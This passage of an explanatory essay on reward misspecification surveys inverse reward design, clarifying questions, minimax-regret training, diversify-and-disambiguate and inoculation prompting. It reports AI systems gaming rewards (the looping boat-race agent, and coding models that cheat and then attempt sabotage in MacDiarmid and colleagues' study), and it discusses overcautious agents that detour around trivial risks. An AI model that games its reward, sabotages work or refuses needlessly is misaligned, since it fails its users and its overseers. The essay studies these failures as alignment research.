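Inverse reward design also doesn't help with surprising behaviour in a familiar situation. The lagoon was part of the boat race from the beginning. An agent using this method would assume that the researchers had designed the reward well for that course, work out that the reward leads to circling in the lagoon, and infer that they probably wanted it to circle. Similarly, the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed in the simple world of food and water for which they had designed them. The method allows for random mistakes but not for such systematic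 ones, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking what the user wants

A robot that is unsure about lava could ask Alice. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether asking questions helps language models find a user's unstated goals. In their example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account and overdraws it.

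The experiments used 500 computer-generated planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing planetary rovers. Each user had between two and six goals, but the researchers gave the model only some of them. The model also saw the plan the user expected it to follow, which rested on false beliefs about the starting situation. It had to name all the user's goals and no others.

None of the four models asked a question without being told to, though the prompt told them to name the goals, so answering immediately was natural. In the second experiment, the researchers told three of the models to ask questions. DeepSeek, another language model, played the user and answered the questions with access to the full list of goals. The table shows how often two of the models got everything right, with the same wording for the final request.

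| Type of puzzle | Gemma without questions | Gemma with questions | Qwen without questions | Qwen with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driving and deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped both models with blocks, but otherwise made little difference to Gemma and mostly made Qwen worse. This may be partly because the models became too ready to add goals. The share of answers that included a goal the user didn't have rose from 11% without questions to 36% with them for Qwen, and from 17% to 33% for Gemma.

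The simulated user, played by DeepSeek, was also unreliable. It sometimes listed the goals, which made the task much easier, and sometimes gave false information, such as that an incomplete list was exhaustive. The models didn't finish every puzzle, so the comparisons don't cover exactly the same puzzles. These were fairly small models that anyone can download, and the results don't show how well the strongest models would do with a real person.

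Unlike most specifiers, DeepSeek had a complete list of what the user wanted. If a real user hasn't thought of an alternative, an open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" may not bring it to mind. A question that names the alternative is much more useful. Wittgenstein's speaker, for instance, could have answered a question about dice at once. One of the models asked whether the user wanted a photograph of a particular object, because the expected plan included calibrating a camera for it. But a system can ask about dice or photographs only if it thinks of them, so it takes on part of the specifier's difficulty.

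### Training where the agent does worst

Questions can't help if an agent has learned the wrong goal and has no uncertainty about it. More varied training levels can prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, as they did in CoinRun. This doesn't work if levels where the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour are too rare, because ordinary training maximises the average reward, which rare levels barely affect.

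Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed paying attention to the worst level instead. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible score there minus the score the agent gets. *Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

minimise, over policies, the maximum regret over levels

An agent that loses 0.8 in every revealing level can pass ordinary training if those levels are rare, as in the earlier example. Minimax-regret training would continue because of the 0.8 loss. If it reduced the largest regret to 0.03, the average loss in deployment couldn't exceed 0.03, however common the revealing levels became, as long as training had covered every kind of level that appeared.

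Because nobody can check every level of a complicated game, a second process looks for levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on those more often. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, these methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, though they didn't always find a policy that met the theoretical standard.

Like He and Dragan's software, these methods can find rare situations, but only ones the level generator can produce. If the coin is beside the wall in every possible level, heading for the wall causes no regret. These methods also measure regret by the stated reward, so they can't detect a reward-seeking model that earns full reward everywhere in training.

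### Learning several goals and asking which was meant

Another approach is to keep more than one interpretation of the training data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained several classifiers together to fit the same labelled examples, while encouraging them to make different predictions about a second, unlabelled set. A person then labelled a few examples to show which classifier had learned the intended distinction.

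Trained on Yudkowsky's pictures of smiles, one classifier might learn to accept only human smiles while another also accepted molecular faces. If the unlabelled pictures included a molecular face, the two would disagree about it and the system could ask a person. That person would only have to recognise that it wasn't the kind of smile they wanted, which is much easier than thinking of molecular faces in advance.

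Lee and colleagues showed that, in image and language tasks, the method could recover the intended distinction even when it coincided with a misleading one in the labelled data. But the unlabelled data must contain cases where the two distinctions give different answers, and the classifiers must differ in a way that matters. For example, a designer might not understand the question if asked whether an agent should find a yellow line by its red signal or its green one.

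### Telling a model that the behaviour is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from training data or rewards that may encourage unwanted behaviour. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or permits that behaviour. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by training a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model could learn both habits from these examples, but the researchers wanted it to learn only the capitals, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.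 The computer security class in the insecure-code experiment may have worked similarly.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

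Inoculation prompting can stop one gap from causing others, but it doesn't close the original gap. Developers also have to know roughly what to permit. A general instruction that cheating is acceptable can cover tricks nobody has listed, but developers can only make use of an instruction about Spanish if they have noticed that the answers are in Spanish.

### Finding gaps or tolerating them

How much each approach helps depends on where the gap is.

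| Case | Looking for gaps beforehand | Making the system cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm flips the Lego block | Training an arm and watching it reveals the problem | Inverse reward design may take the flip as intended |
| Robot reaches lava | Helps only if a person or program suggests lava | The robot takes a detour |
| Robot presses too hard on an arm | Helps if somebody thinks to measure force | Helps if the robot can sense force and treats unfamiliar levels as risky |
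| User asks an agent to "delete the old one" | The user may not realise that several branches fit | The agent asks which one |

Searching for other ways to meet a goal fails when no person or machine involved produces the relevant alternative, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show how many alternatives remain. Adding a rule for each alternative found has the limits already described. Still, a designer who finds a gap early can often fix it without making the system less useful.

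A cautious system needs a prior that allows for unfamiliar terrain being bad. Nobody has to think of lava specifically, and the more general possibility is much easier to think of in advance. If Alice's robot assumed lava was worth either 0 or +1, the worst case for the direct route would be 16 points, and the robot would drive through the lava. But a prior that allows anything unfamiliar to be disastrous would leave the robot unable to do much.

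Caution is easiest to justify when the possible damage is large. In the example, the robot loses 4 points by taking the detour if the lava turns out to be harmless. If the lava is either harmless or means a loss of 10 points, the detour is better on average only when the chance of harm is above 40%. If the loss would be 1,000 points, a chance above 0.4% is enough. A robot that always plans for the worst case will waste a lot of time on detours around small risks.

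The two approaches can also use the same inference method. He and Dragan used the inference from inverse reward design to choose which situations to show a designer, instead of having the robot avoid whatever it was unsure about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. If Alice's robot asks her about something unfamiliar before entering it, it can avoid the lava without giving up the gold, as long as she is available and can tell them apart.
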